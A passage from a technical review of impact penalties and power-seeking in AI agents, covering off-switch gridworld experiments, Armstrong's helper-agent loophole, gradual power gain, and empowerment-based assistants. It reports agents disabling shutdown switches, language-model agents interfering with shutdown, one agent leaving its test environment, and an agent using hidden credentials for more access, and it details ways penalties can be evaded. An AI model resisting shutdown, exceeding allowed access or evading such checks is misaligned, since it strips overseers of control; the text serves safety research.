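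### Letting designers switch the agent off

Shutdown is an outside event that removes nearly all of an agent's options at once, so an agent that maximizes goal-averaged value has a strong reason to prevent it. Taking the minimum with the baseline removes that reason, because the inactive reference agent would be shut down and unable to complete any future task. But taking the minimum doesn't give the agent a reason to accept shutdown. The guarantee against interference covers only an agent with no task, and an agent with a task may still have a reason to stay on to finish it.

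Turner and colleagues tested this in *Conservative Agency* with a grid called Correction. The agent has to reach a goal, but the episode ends after two steps, before it can get there, unless it first disables an off switch. The best result is therefore that the agent leaves the switch alone and doesn't finish the task. Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same grid for their 2019 revision. In the results below, "absolute" penalties count gains as well as losses.

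| Study | Penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Unreachability | Left the switch on | Left it on | Not run |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Loss-only | Left it on | Disabled it | Not run |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Absolute | Left it on | Left it on | Not run |
| Turner and colleagues | Loss-only | Not run | Disabled it | Disabled it |
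| Turner and colleagues | Absolute, with rollouts | Disabled it | Left it on | Left it on |
| Turner and colleagues | Absolute, without rollouts | Not run | Not run | Disabled it |

The results in the inaction column support the earlier argument about an agent hiding in the factory to avoid shutdown. Staying on counts only as a gain, so the loss-only agents disabled the switch without a penalty. For the absolute agents, the penalty on that gain was larger than the reward for reaching the goal.

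The absolute penalty also applies to losses, including when an agent switches itself off though it would have stayed on by default. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it.

AUP passed only when it used inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent kept doing nothing. Without them, the Q-value of a no-op is calculated as if the agent does nothing for one step and then acts optimally, which can include disabling the switch on the next step. The no-op therefore looks almost as good for the auxiliary goals as disabling the switch now, even though an agent that kept choosing it would soon be off. In a simplified case from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is on. Disabling the switch at the first opportunity then brings a penalty of 1. If the calculation compared disabling the switch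 with actual shutdown, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

This is a serious weakness for the version of AUP that is easiest to scale. The SafeLife agent also used no rollouts, but its levels had no off switch, so its results don't show whether it would have disabled one.

In the Correction grid, AUP without rollouts left the switch alone only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. At those weights, the scaled penalty stops the agent from finishing its task, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch.

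The two studies disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch on because disabling it is irreversible, and a penalty for departing from the starting state discourages irreversible changes. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, which they attribute to delayed effects, as in the version without rollouts. A simpler explanation may be that the agent is on at the start, so shutdown is a large departure from the baseline, which the agent can avoid by disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues' agent looked several steps ahead and would have counted the coming shutdown as an impact. Krakovna and colleagues' agents compared only the current state with the baseline, and the episode ended at shutdown. Krakovna noted the disagreement in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* but didn't explain it.

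Krakovna and colleagues did not test stepwise inaction because their rollout code assumed a deterministic environment, which Correction is not. They also found that the difference between loss-only and absolute penalties did not hold in another off-switch grid, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. So the result depends partly on how a designer represents shutdown, since a stuck agent may have very different auxiliary values from one whose episode has ended.

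Even in the favorable cases, the agent accepts shutdown only because the penalty is larger than the reward for avoiding it. With a large enough task reward, it would disable the switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses this by ranking five objectives, from highest to lowest: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh the objectives above it. The low-impact term is a version of AUP that still penalizes gains, but in Nayebi's proof for a one-round game, the agent waits for the human's decision because of the first objective, so shutdown no longer depends on AUP alone.

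More recent shutdown tests use language-model agents. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes one by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. *SurvAIval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, lists eight pressures that could make such behavior more likely, including permanent deletion and having no one review the agent's actions. The benchmark attributes the incentive to the agent's objective, not to a survival instinct. The Correction grid is a very simple example, where the ordinary agent disables the switch only because it is in the way of the goal.

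### Waiting for the real goal

Designers chose both the penalty on losses and the penalty on absolute changes by hand. In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues asked what an ideal agent would do if it knew that it would receive its real goal later. In their delayed-specification game, a human knows the true reward function and reveals it to an AI assistant at a random time, after which the assistant acts optimally. Until then, the assistant can't learn anything about the goal but still has to decide how to act. An Uber driver between customers has a similar problem and does well to wait near many likely pickups.

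Let $t$ be the time at which the human reveals the goal, and let $\bar{R}(s)$ be the reward of state $s$ averaged over the goals the assistant considers possible. Turner and colleagues proved that the assistant's expected return, rescaled to an average per step, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\right].$$

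The first term is the reward the assistant collects, on average, up to the moment it learns the goal. The second is the POWER of the state it is in at that moment. The derivation splits the return at time $t$, when the assistant learns the goal. From then on, the assistant collects the optimal value of $s_t$ under the true goal. Averaging this over the possible goals gives the goal-averaged value of $s_t$, which the previous section split into the average reward of $s_t$ and a multiple of its POWER.

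If the average reward is the same in every state, the first term doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so the best policy maximizes expected discounted POWER at the time of the reveal. The averages are equal when each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution, as with the auxiliary rewards that AUP used on small grids. If the human never reveals the goal, POWER is useless and the assistant should maximize average reward.

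The solution is especially simple if the human has the same probability $p$ of revealing the goal at every step. The assistant can then treat the problem as an ordinary one with the reward

$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\bar{V}(s)$$

and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, where $\bar{V}$ is goal-averaged value. Suppose $p = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.996$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first part of this reward is at most 0.9, while the second can be as high as 25. Preparing for the future goal can easily matter more than anything the assistant earns while it waits.

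Turner and colleagues point out that the future-task method is approximately a special case of this result, in which each goal is to reach a single state. This applies to the version without a reference agent, the one that took the sushi. So the ideal assistant in this game would also interfere with people's activities if those activities threatened tasks it might later receive.

They also rewrite the solution so that it resembles an impact penalty. The agent receives the average reward minus a multiple of the difference between the value it would have had by doing nothing and the value it has now. But this version rewards gains as much as it penalizes losses. And because the agent can't affect what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, subtracting that value doesn't change the best policy. Comparing with inaction from the start therefore doesn't stop an agent from seeking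 power. The effect depends on how the designer uses the difference, such as by taking its absolute value or ignoring gains.

Turner and colleagues warn against taking the solution as advice. An agent that maximizes its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective, or may go so far away that they can no longer easily reach it. The game's assumptions rule this out, since the human always communicates the goal eventually, at a time that does not depend on what the assistant does.

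A small change to the game shows why this assumption matters. Suppose each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the assistant is very patient. It can wait in a place that leads to two end states, where POWER is 2/3, or in one that leads to three, where POWER is 3/4. The human can always reach the first place, but reaches the second only with probability $q$. If the human never arrives, the assistant picks an end state without knowing the rewards and earns 1/2 on average. The second place is therefore worth $\tfrac{3}{4}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$, which is more than 2/3 only if $q$ is above 2/3. When $q$ is lower than that, an assistant that took this into account would give up an option to stay within the human's reach, while one that maximized POWER would still choose the second place.

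### What the scores measured

Turner and colleagues got the scores in the section on AUP from this game, revealing the goal after ten steps. On random goals, AUP beat an ordinary agent by an average of 15.59 points in Options and 1.22 in Damage. Both averages are higher than the medians because AUP did much better on a minority of goals.

We can convert these averages into POWER. Random goals have nearly the same average reward in every state, so the first ten steps contribute almost nothing to the difference between the agents. With $\gamma = 0.996$, one unit of POWER at step ten corresponds to about 239 points. The AUP agent therefore had about 0.065 more POWER than the ordinary agent in Options and about 0.005 more in Damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. On these goals, scoring high for avoiding side effects means having high POWER. AUP did well because the ordinary agent's actions had reduced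 its own POWER, and neither grid had much POWER to gain.

The test with a goal that penalizes the side effect measures something else, and AUP led by a wide margin on it in both grids. In Damage, then, the side effect barely affected the average score over random goals but greatly lowered the score on the goal the designers had in mind. An agent that maximized only its average score over random goals would have had little reason to avoid the person.

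Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to the game. They write that choosing a baseline, and whether to penalize losses, absolute changes or the plain difference, remains "more of an art than a science".

### Removing the absolute value

An appendix to the same paper reports a test of the plain difference. Turner and colleagues trained an agent with AUP's penalty but without the absolute value, so that gains and losses could cancel. It learned the same policies as AUP in both grids and got the same scores. With $G$ for the average gain and $L$ for the average loss, the formula as printed, reading the sum as covering the whole difference, comes to

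$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,(G - L).$$

It is hard to see how this formula could have produced that result in Options. Pushing the crate into the corner lowers the average value across goals, so $G - L$ is negative and the agent receives a bonus. Judging from the scores, the crate changes the average value by roughly 16, so with $\lambda$ at 0.01 the bonus would be about 0.16. The experiment scaled the task reward down to 0.004 for each step at the goal, so the bonus would equal the reward for about 40 steps there, and an episode lasts only 20. The ordinary agent already pushes the crate into the corner without a bonus, so adding one should not make it stop.

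The most likely explanation is that Turner and colleagues ran a slightly different agent from the one specified in their paper. They describe the objective as penalizing changes in average value, which would fit a penalty on the absolute change in the average, $|G - L|$. A reversed sign would also fit the result. It would have rewarded the agent for increasing its goal-averaged value, and the agent would have behaved exactly like one with AUP's penalty.

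The next table compares the effect of each formula on two actions. Pushing the crate into a corner in Options mostly causes losses. Disabling the switch in Correction mostly brings gains when compared with actual shutdown.

| Term added to the task reward | Cornering the crate | Disabling the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| $-\lambda(G+L)$, AUP | Penalty | Penalty |
| $-\lambda L$, loss-only | Penalty | No effect |
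| $-\lambda\lvert G-L\rvert$, absolute change in the average | Penalty | Penalty |
| $-\lambda(G-L)$, as printed | Bonus | Penalty |
| $+\lambda(G-L)$, sign reversed | Penalty | Bonus |

Four of the five formulas discourage cornering the crate, including the one that rewards power. Options doesn't distinguish between these four because the agent has so little to gain there. It starts with the crate free to move, finds no resources, and faces no threat of shutdown. Walking to a better-placed square raises its average value slightly, but it loses that gain when it walks away. The agent can lose far more options than it can gain, so an agent that seeks power and one that only preserves its options both leave the crate out of the corner.

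Damage is no more informative, because the average change is so small that, with $\lambda = 0.01$, it is worth only about three steps at the goal. Each agent also used just 20 random auxiliary rewards. Since about half of all random goals hardly changed or did slightly worse under AUP, a set of 20 could by chance have shown either a gain or a loss.

The Correction grid would have distinguished most of these formulas, but the 2022 experiments did not include it. Even Correction would not distinguish AUP from a penalty on the absolute change in the average. That would require a test in which the agent could become less able to achieve some goals and more able to achieve others, so that the gains and losses cancel in the average while AUP still counts both.

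## Where a penalty on measured options misses real power

Even a test that distinguished all of these formulas would not show whether an agent can gain power without changing the values that the penalty measures. Turner and several other researchers debated that question in 2019 and 2020, mostly in blog posts and comments.

### The case for penalizing power alone

In a series of posts called *Reframing Impact*, Turner argued that a penalty on gaining power could prevent catastrophes without any information about what people value. Turner counts an event as a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. Some events, such as an asteroid strike, would do this to nearly everyone, including a person, a paperclip-making AI and a trout. Turner thinks most human catastrophes are like this, because people who still have energy, time and resources can usually build something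 they value. An AI system would seldom cause such an event for its own sake. It would do so because taking control away from people helped it achieve its goal.

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that goals that don't match what people want tend to make catastrophic behavior optimal because they give an agent a reason to seek power. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an agent that wants to hurt people, or one that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. But if the conjecture is right, an agent with no reason to gain power will rarely have a reason to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal is bad. For example, such an agent might read a manual and make a few more paperclips without trying to take over the steel supply.

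The conjecture goes well beyond what the power-seeking theorems prove. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, finds similar problems in an older model of power-seeking by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, so the gap is not limited to Turner's mathematics. Krakovna had a more practical doubt, which was that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. Suppose an AI system designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. If the pandemic doesn't help it design more viruses, a penalty on gaining power will not discourage it from being careless.

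Even if catastrophic plans tend to involve seeking power, there can be exceptions. A penalty changes which plan is best for the agent, and the new best plan could be one of those exceptions.

### Using the agent's own reward

Turner had come to doubt that random auxiliary rewards could restrain a very capable agent. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. The auxiliary value rises if the agent gathers resources or escapes shutdown, so Turner considered it a good proxy for power. But the agent could build a machine that watches its behavior. If the agent ever started to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine would limit the agent to its original chance of survival. The auxiliary value would then stay the same, however much power the agent gained for its real goal.

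Turner's solution was to use the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward. An agent wants power to do better at $R$, so any power that is useful to it should raise its value under $R$. The agent can't keep that value low without undermining its own plans.

Turner made three further changes. The new penalty ignores reward that the agent collects immediately. It applies only to increases, because an agent with a modest plan will often pass up chances to do better. And instead of dividing by the agent's total prospects, it divides by what the agent would lose by waiting one step. With $s_a$ for the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ for the state after a no-op, the penalty is

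$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Turner tried this in the Correction grid. With the new version, the agent disabled the off switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for AUP without rollouts. The new version also no longer penalized the agent for finishing the level.

To calculate the penalty for a single step, suppose that waiting changes nothing and that the agent takes the best possible step, which brings no immediate reward. Then $V_R(s) = \gamma V_R(s_a)$. The numerator is $(1/\gamma - 1)V_R(s)$ and the denominator is $(1-\gamma)V_R(s)$, so the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$, or a little over $\lambda$. Each step of the best available plan therefore incurs about the same penalty, whether the plan ends with an apple on a plate or with control of the world.

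This could still work in a rich environment. Suppose seizing control is worth 10 and takes 100 steps, while a modest job is worth 0.2 and takes three. The three steps of the job bring the agent no closer to control, so they incur no penalty. The hundred steps toward control incur a total penalty of about $100\lambda$, which is more than 10 if $\lambda$ is above 0.1 (ignoring discounting). But if the agent finds a way to seize control in five steps, $\lambda$ has to be above 2 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. And if the best plan is just to do the task well, the penalty applies to every step of ordinary work.

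### The dispute over the new version

Krakovna was surprised by the proposal because the agent's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want; otherwise nobody would need an impact penalty. Random rewards have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about, while the task reward covers only the task. A sweeping robot's ability to sweep doesn't depend on the vase, so under the new penalty it could break the vase without being penalized. Krakovna concluded that this version could not prevent side effects even in principle, and that the good results with random rewards in SafeLife were not evidence for it.

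Turner agreed that it would do badly in SafeLife but said it was meant for a different problem. In SafeLife, people can affect a level only through the agent, so an agent that preserves its own options also preserves theirs. A superintelligent system would share the world with people and could take power from them. Turner expected such a system to avoid breaking vases anyway while people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. Krakovna replied that if she cared about the green patterns and the agent destroyed them all, it would be little comfort that the agent had not sought power.

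Rohin Shah, who co-authored the power-seeking theorems, questioned the idea behind the new penalty. He did not know what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it, except to take whatever reward was immediately available. He asked, for example, what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner compared the idea to a manager asking an employee to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the employee could then repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects.

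Shah also had a technical objection. If a perfect planner in a predictable world intends to seize control, its value under $R$ already includes the rewards of doing so. Carrying out the plan therefore never makes the agent more able to achieve its goal than it expected to be. A penalty can detect a gain only if it compares the plan with something artificially worse, such as waiting for a step. Random auxiliary rewards avoid this problem because the agent isn't following the best plan for any of them. Shah therefore thought the original AUP was a much better proxy for power and would fail only in odd circumstances or when an agent was searching for ways to fool it.

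The per-step penalties above support Shah's view, because they depend on how closely the agent follows its best plan, not on how much power the plan brings. Krakovna predicted that, depending on $\lambda$, the agent would either do nothing or maximize its reward. The Correction grid can't test this prediction, because the agent has to disable the switch to finish the task and so has no behavior available that is both useful and modest. She proposed an environment in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The penalty would have to produce the first behavior at some value of $\lambda$.

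Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against these particular equations, but still thought a better version of the idea might exist. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to stop power-seeking by modifying what an agent maximizes. Even with a perfect penalty, competition would tempt companies to keep allowing their systems a little more impact. Training might also produce an agent whose goal differs from the one its designers wrote down, and that goal might not include the penalty.

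### An agent that builds a helper

Stuart Armstrong found a more general way for an agent to get around these penalties, which is to build a helper that does the work. His 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, explains this with a small grid. The agent gets its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary reward is for a robot reaching a red button, and the penalty measures how well the agent could make that happen. Parts for a second robot lie nearby.

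Suppose the agent starts eight squares from the red button and $\gamma = 0.9$, so its auxiliary value is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The short route to the blue button passes right next to the red one, where the auxiliary value would be 0.9. With the inaction baseline and a penalty on gains, the agent would have to take a long detour if it went itself. But it can stay where it is and send the helper along the short route. Its auxiliary value then remains 0.43, so the penalty is zero.

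The trick works only if the helper ignores the agent's orders. Otherwise, the agent could tell it to step onto the red button, and the agent's auxiliary value would rise as the helper approached. The helper also must not be heading for the red button on its own, because that would raise the agent's auxiliary value too. So the penalty no longer limits the helper's abilities, though it still limits how the helper acts.

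The stepwise baseline is easier to evade because it never penalizes doing nothing. The agent only has to finish building the helper without changing its own auxiliary values. Armstrong's agent programs the helper to wait for two turns and then act freely. If the red button is close enough, the agent could still reach it before the helper moves, so switching on the helper incurs no penalty. The agent then does nothing, which keeps the penalty at zero while the helper does whatever it wants. With inaction rollouts, the helper faces roughly the same limits as under the inaction baseline, because the rollouts extend far enough to include what it does while the agent waits.

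Penalties on losses worked better. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to the helper, the agent can't reach the red button itself, so its auxiliary value falls unless the helper obeys it. Armstrong concluded that, with the inaction baseline, a helper lets an agent gain more power than the penalty is meant to allow, but not lose more. He thought this undermines AUP, which is meant to limit power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach.

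The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can also lower it without a helper, by restricting its own future actions. For example, if it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it.

Turner had expected AUP to treat building a powerful successor as no less an impact than becoming one. In a 2018 post, written under the name TurnTrout, Turner also proposed a safeguard called intent verification, which adds a large penalty to any action that doesn't make the agent better able to achieve its task than doing nothing would. An agent that disables its own steering should fail this test unless doing so helps with the task. But the basic test works only if each action is small. An agent that can "build a helper" in a single action could hide a useless restriction inside that useful action.

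The version of AUP that uses the agent's own reward was partly an answer to Armstrong, since an agent has little to gain from a trick that reduces its ability to earn that reward. Armstrong replied with a helper that takes $N$ turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the helper restrains the agent for one turn and then starts maximizing $R$. If the agent finishes a turn late, the helper starts maximizing $R$ immediately. Pausing and continuing to build are then equally good for $R$, so neither incurs a penalty. Turner basically agreed that this was a problem.

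Intent verification would catch this plan, because continuing to build is no better than waiting. But together the two safeguards would penalize both steps that improve the agent's future prospects and steps that don't help with the task. The agent could avoid both penalties only by doing nothing or by collecting reward within immediate reach, the behavior Shah had predicted.

To count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, the program would first need to recognize a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling toward the blue button could do the same job, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could choose to do. One commenter thought the underlying problem was that the penalty doesn't distinguish helpers from people. A designer could avoid relying on the agent's abilities by measuring people's options directly.

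Turner was encouraged that so many earlier objections had been fixable. Armstrong replied that he had always broken the next version too, though he was surprised that the limit on losing power had survived.

### Many small steps

An agent may also be able to gain power gradually. As Lindner and colleagues note, the stepwise baseline ignores everything the agent did before its latest action. If a designer measured penalties against this baseline and blocked any action with a penalty above 0.2, the agent could still take a hundred actions with a penalty of 0.1 each.

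AUP subtracts penalties from the reward instead of blocking actions, so small penalties add up. Suppose an agent raises its auxiliary value from 1 to 11 when waiting would have left it unchanged. Ignoring discounting, the unscaled penalties total 10, whether the agent does this in one step or a hundred. The scaling in *Conservative Agency* divides each penalty by what the agent can already achieve. A single jump is still penalized by 10, but the penalties for a hundred equal steps total only about 2.4, because each gain increases the divisor for the next step. Turner gave this effect as a reason for changing the scaling.

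A penalty based on optimal values also stays small when an agent gains power slowly. Suppose an agent could seize control in 100 steps and would then earn 1 per step under its auxiliary goal. With $\gamma = 0.996$, control is worth 250, but the auxiliary value is already 167 before the agent acts, because it is calculated as if the agent will carry out the plan. Each step raises the value by only 0.4% compared with waiting. With $\lambda = 1$, the scaled penalties for all 100 steps add up to 0.4, the same as for walking 100 steps toward a distant charger. Inaction rollouts make little difference unless something, such as a shutdown, would prevent the agent from starting later.

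In the 2018 version of AUP, the agent had a fixed impact budget. Turner measured the budget in units of some small action, such as making one paperclip, and had the agent count its past penalties over a long period, such as 100 years. Without this count, an agent that would never plan to press a button more than five times might press it forever if it kept being unlucky, because each new plan would ignore earlier penalties.

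A budget limits gradual gains only if the penalty counts them. A commenter on the 2018 post imagined an agent with a 100-step plan to seize control, and a device that watches the agent and can delay it by one step. The device is meant to make acting and waiting look equally good for every auxiliary goal. If it worked, the penalty would be zero and the budget would not shrink.

### Errors in the estimates

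These loopholes all work even if the value estimates are perfect. Lindner and colleagues also leave learning errors aside, because they define side effects as those that would occur even under an optimal policy. The analysis that follows is therefore not theirs, but it needs only simple assumptions about how an agent chooses.

Suppose a network's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5. An agent that maximizes its options compares fifty equally good states. On average, the network will overestimate the best-looking one by 1.1, so the agent will go there for options that don't exist.

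Suppose an agent with an AUP penalty can choose among fifty shortcuts, each of which really lowers its auxiliary value by 1. Each shortcut has only about a 5% chance of an estimated change within 0.2 of zero, but there is a 91% chance that at least one of the fifty will look that harmless. If they all save the same amount of time, the agent will choose the one that looks least harmful. A penalty that would almost always work against a single shortcut will usually fail when the agent can search through many.

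An agent with such a penalty seeks out actions whose effects the network doesn't detect. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent also seeks out harmful actions that the network wrongly scores as gains.

More accurate estimates would help. To keep the chance of overlooking a harmful shortcut below 10%, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.28 with fifty shortcuts and about 0.20 with 5,000. But accuracy can also make a penalty harder to use. Lindner and colleagues point out that their objection about chaotic environments applies more strongly to agents that predict the effects of their actions in more detail. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances the agent did not cause, instead of comparing two particular futures.

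Errors in practice are also unlikely to be independent. If the network overestimates the values of acting and waiting by the same amount, the error cancels. But if it doesn't distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, it assigns the same value to breaking the vase and waiting, so the penalty for breaking it is always zero. Adding more auxiliary goals won't help if the same network estimates all their values. An agent that maximizes its options might also break the vase, but this error doesn't give it a false option to pursue.

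Experience also corrects some errors more easily than others. An agent that visits an overvalued state can then lower its estimate. An agent that breaks an overlooked vase may also learn from that, but too late to save the vase. If the network exaggerates the damage an action would do, the agent avoids the action and never gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

In the SafeLife levels, the Q-network stayed frozen during the last stage of training, so the agent had plenty of time to find harmful actions that the penalty missed. AUP still reduced side effects in those levels.

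## Counting people's options instead of the agent's

Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent can do, although their purpose is to protect what people can do. The agent's abilities work as a stand-in for people's when both depend on the same things. If a robot breaks a vase, neither the robot nor anyone else can put flowers in it, so the robot's loss roughly indicates what people have lost.

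Seizing a resource can increase an agent's options while reducing other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose this raises every auxiliary value of the assistant from 0.5 to 0.7, while the manager's colleagues drop from 0.5 to 0.3 on all their goals. As with the agent that grabbed a resource, only AUP penalizes this, and its penalty would still be 0.2 if the colleagues had lost nothing. Other harms to people barely affect the agent's own options. A drone that drops a heavy crate at the foot of the stairs can still fly to every floor, so both penalties stay close to zero even though people lose access to the upper floors.

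An alternative is to estimate other people's options directly. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds other agents' expected value to the acting agent's reward, assuming they act after it, from the state it leaves behind. The acting agent needs only a probability distribution over what the others might value, not their identities or actual goals. A coefficient sets how much weight their expected value gets, from none to more than the agent's own reward. This resembles the future-task method, but the future tasks belong to others. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) also argues for considering how an action affects the future options of everyone involved.

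### From the agent's empowerment to a person's

Much of this work uses empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, meaning how much knowing the actions helps predict those states. Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment helps it explore, but this is also the clearest case of a program maximizing an estimate of its own options. Ellis, Myers and colleagues warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a "general power-seeking agent".

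In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) had an assistant raise a person's empowerment instead of its own, so it doesn't have to guess what the person wants. It opens doors because the person can then reach more rooms. Empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they approximated it by simulating the person moving at random many times and measuring how widely the end points spread. They tested the approach with real users, but it could not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal.

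Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the random simulations with a learned estimate. They use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behavior instead of the best possible behavior. If the person takes action $a^H$ and the assistant takes action $a^R$ in state $s$, and the world later reaches state $s^+$, the assistant's reward is

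$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}.$$

The ratio divides the probability of that future given the person's action by its probability when the action is unknown. Suppose a person at a fork turns left or right equally often, and each turn leads to a different room. Knowing the turn doubles the probability of the room that follows, so the reward is 1 bit. If clutter sends the person to the wrong room a quarter of the time, the average reward falls to 0.19 bits. The assistant can increase its reward by clearing the clutter, without knowing which room the person prefers.

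The assistant doesn't have these probabilities, so it trains three neural networks to estimate the ratio. The first converts the state and both actions into a list of numbers, the second does the same without the person's action, and the third converts a future state. The training data pairs present moments with futures that really followed and with futures taken from other examples. Training raises the score for how well the lists match in real pairs and lowers it in false ones. Each score then approximates the logarithm of how much more likely a future is given the inputs than it is in general. Subtracting the second network's score from the first's cancels the future's general likelihood and leaves the reward above, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The future states come from a random number of steps ahead, so the estimate also covers delayed effects. An ordinary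 reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the assistant on this reward.

On a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way, the older proxy did as well as the new method with two blocks and learned faster. With five or more, it did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random, while the new method did much better. Myers and colleagues also tested the assistants in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with the new assistant, 69.3 with a random one, 39.2 with one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5.1 with one that used the older proxy. The team did worse with the last two than with the random assistant, which suggests that they were getting in the cook's way.

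Myers and colleagues also proved that the person's reward, averaged over goals, is at least a constant times the square root of effective empowerment. This average is the human counterpart of goal-averaged value, computed with the person's actual behavior instead of an optimal policy. For the proof, they assume that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly, that the person can reach every state and is more likely to choose better actions, and that the discount factor is close enough to 1. But the theorem gives only a lower limit on the average, and that limit can rise while the average falls.

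Effective empowerment also doesn't count options that people have but never use. If someone always does the same thing in a given state, the action gives no new information and the estimate is zero, however many other actions they could take.

### Writing the obvious part and stopping

Ellis and colleagues use this property in their method, Empower. When programmers write routine code, their next keystrokes are easy to predict and so have little empowerment. Empower trains a coding assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

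The training program picks a random point in an existing piece of code and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the next four tokens (words or word fragments) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

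This training requires no ratings from people. The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each paired with an attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B. Gemma then played the programmer on 554 test problems. It solved more than twice as many on the first try with help from a small Llama model trained this way as it did with the best alternative assistant.

In a double-blind study with 18 people, 78% preferred Empower to an untrained assistant whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of what they accepted from Empower. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Some of the preference may have been for fewer interruptions. Participants did not find Empower's suggestions significantly more relevant.

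Empower measures how surprising the next piece of text is, not what a programmer could go on to build. Surprise gives only an approximate upper limit on the empowerment of writing that text. A surprising piece of text may be an important design choice or just an odd variable name.

### Measuring a language-model agent's own influence

The estimator that Myers and colleagues built for people also works on an agent's own actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner adapted it to agents that read and write text in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025). They convert each observation into a short list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. They then compare the scores with and without the agent's action, as before.

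In two text games small enough to calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states nearly correctly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The agents' average empowerment also correlated with their average reward. For instance, without step-by-step reasoning, empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits.

The results were more mixed in realistic settings. Song and colleagues compared four models on copies of real websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of the four areas but not at all in online shopping, and the correlation across all four was only 0.39. On the Reddit copy, one model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it was failing its tasks. In a retail customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment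 because their invalid commands produced a wide variety of error messages.

In the experiment most relevant to power-seeking, the agent was no longer logged in automatically, so to do its tasks it had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The estimate was higher for actions that gave the agent more access, although nobody had labeled them. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative average also shows the size of the estimator's errors.

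Song and colleagues suggest using the estimate to screen agents for power-seeking, and also as a training objective to make agents more capable. An agent trained on that objective would have a reason to enter any valid password it found, whether or not its task required one.

### Helping one person at another's expense

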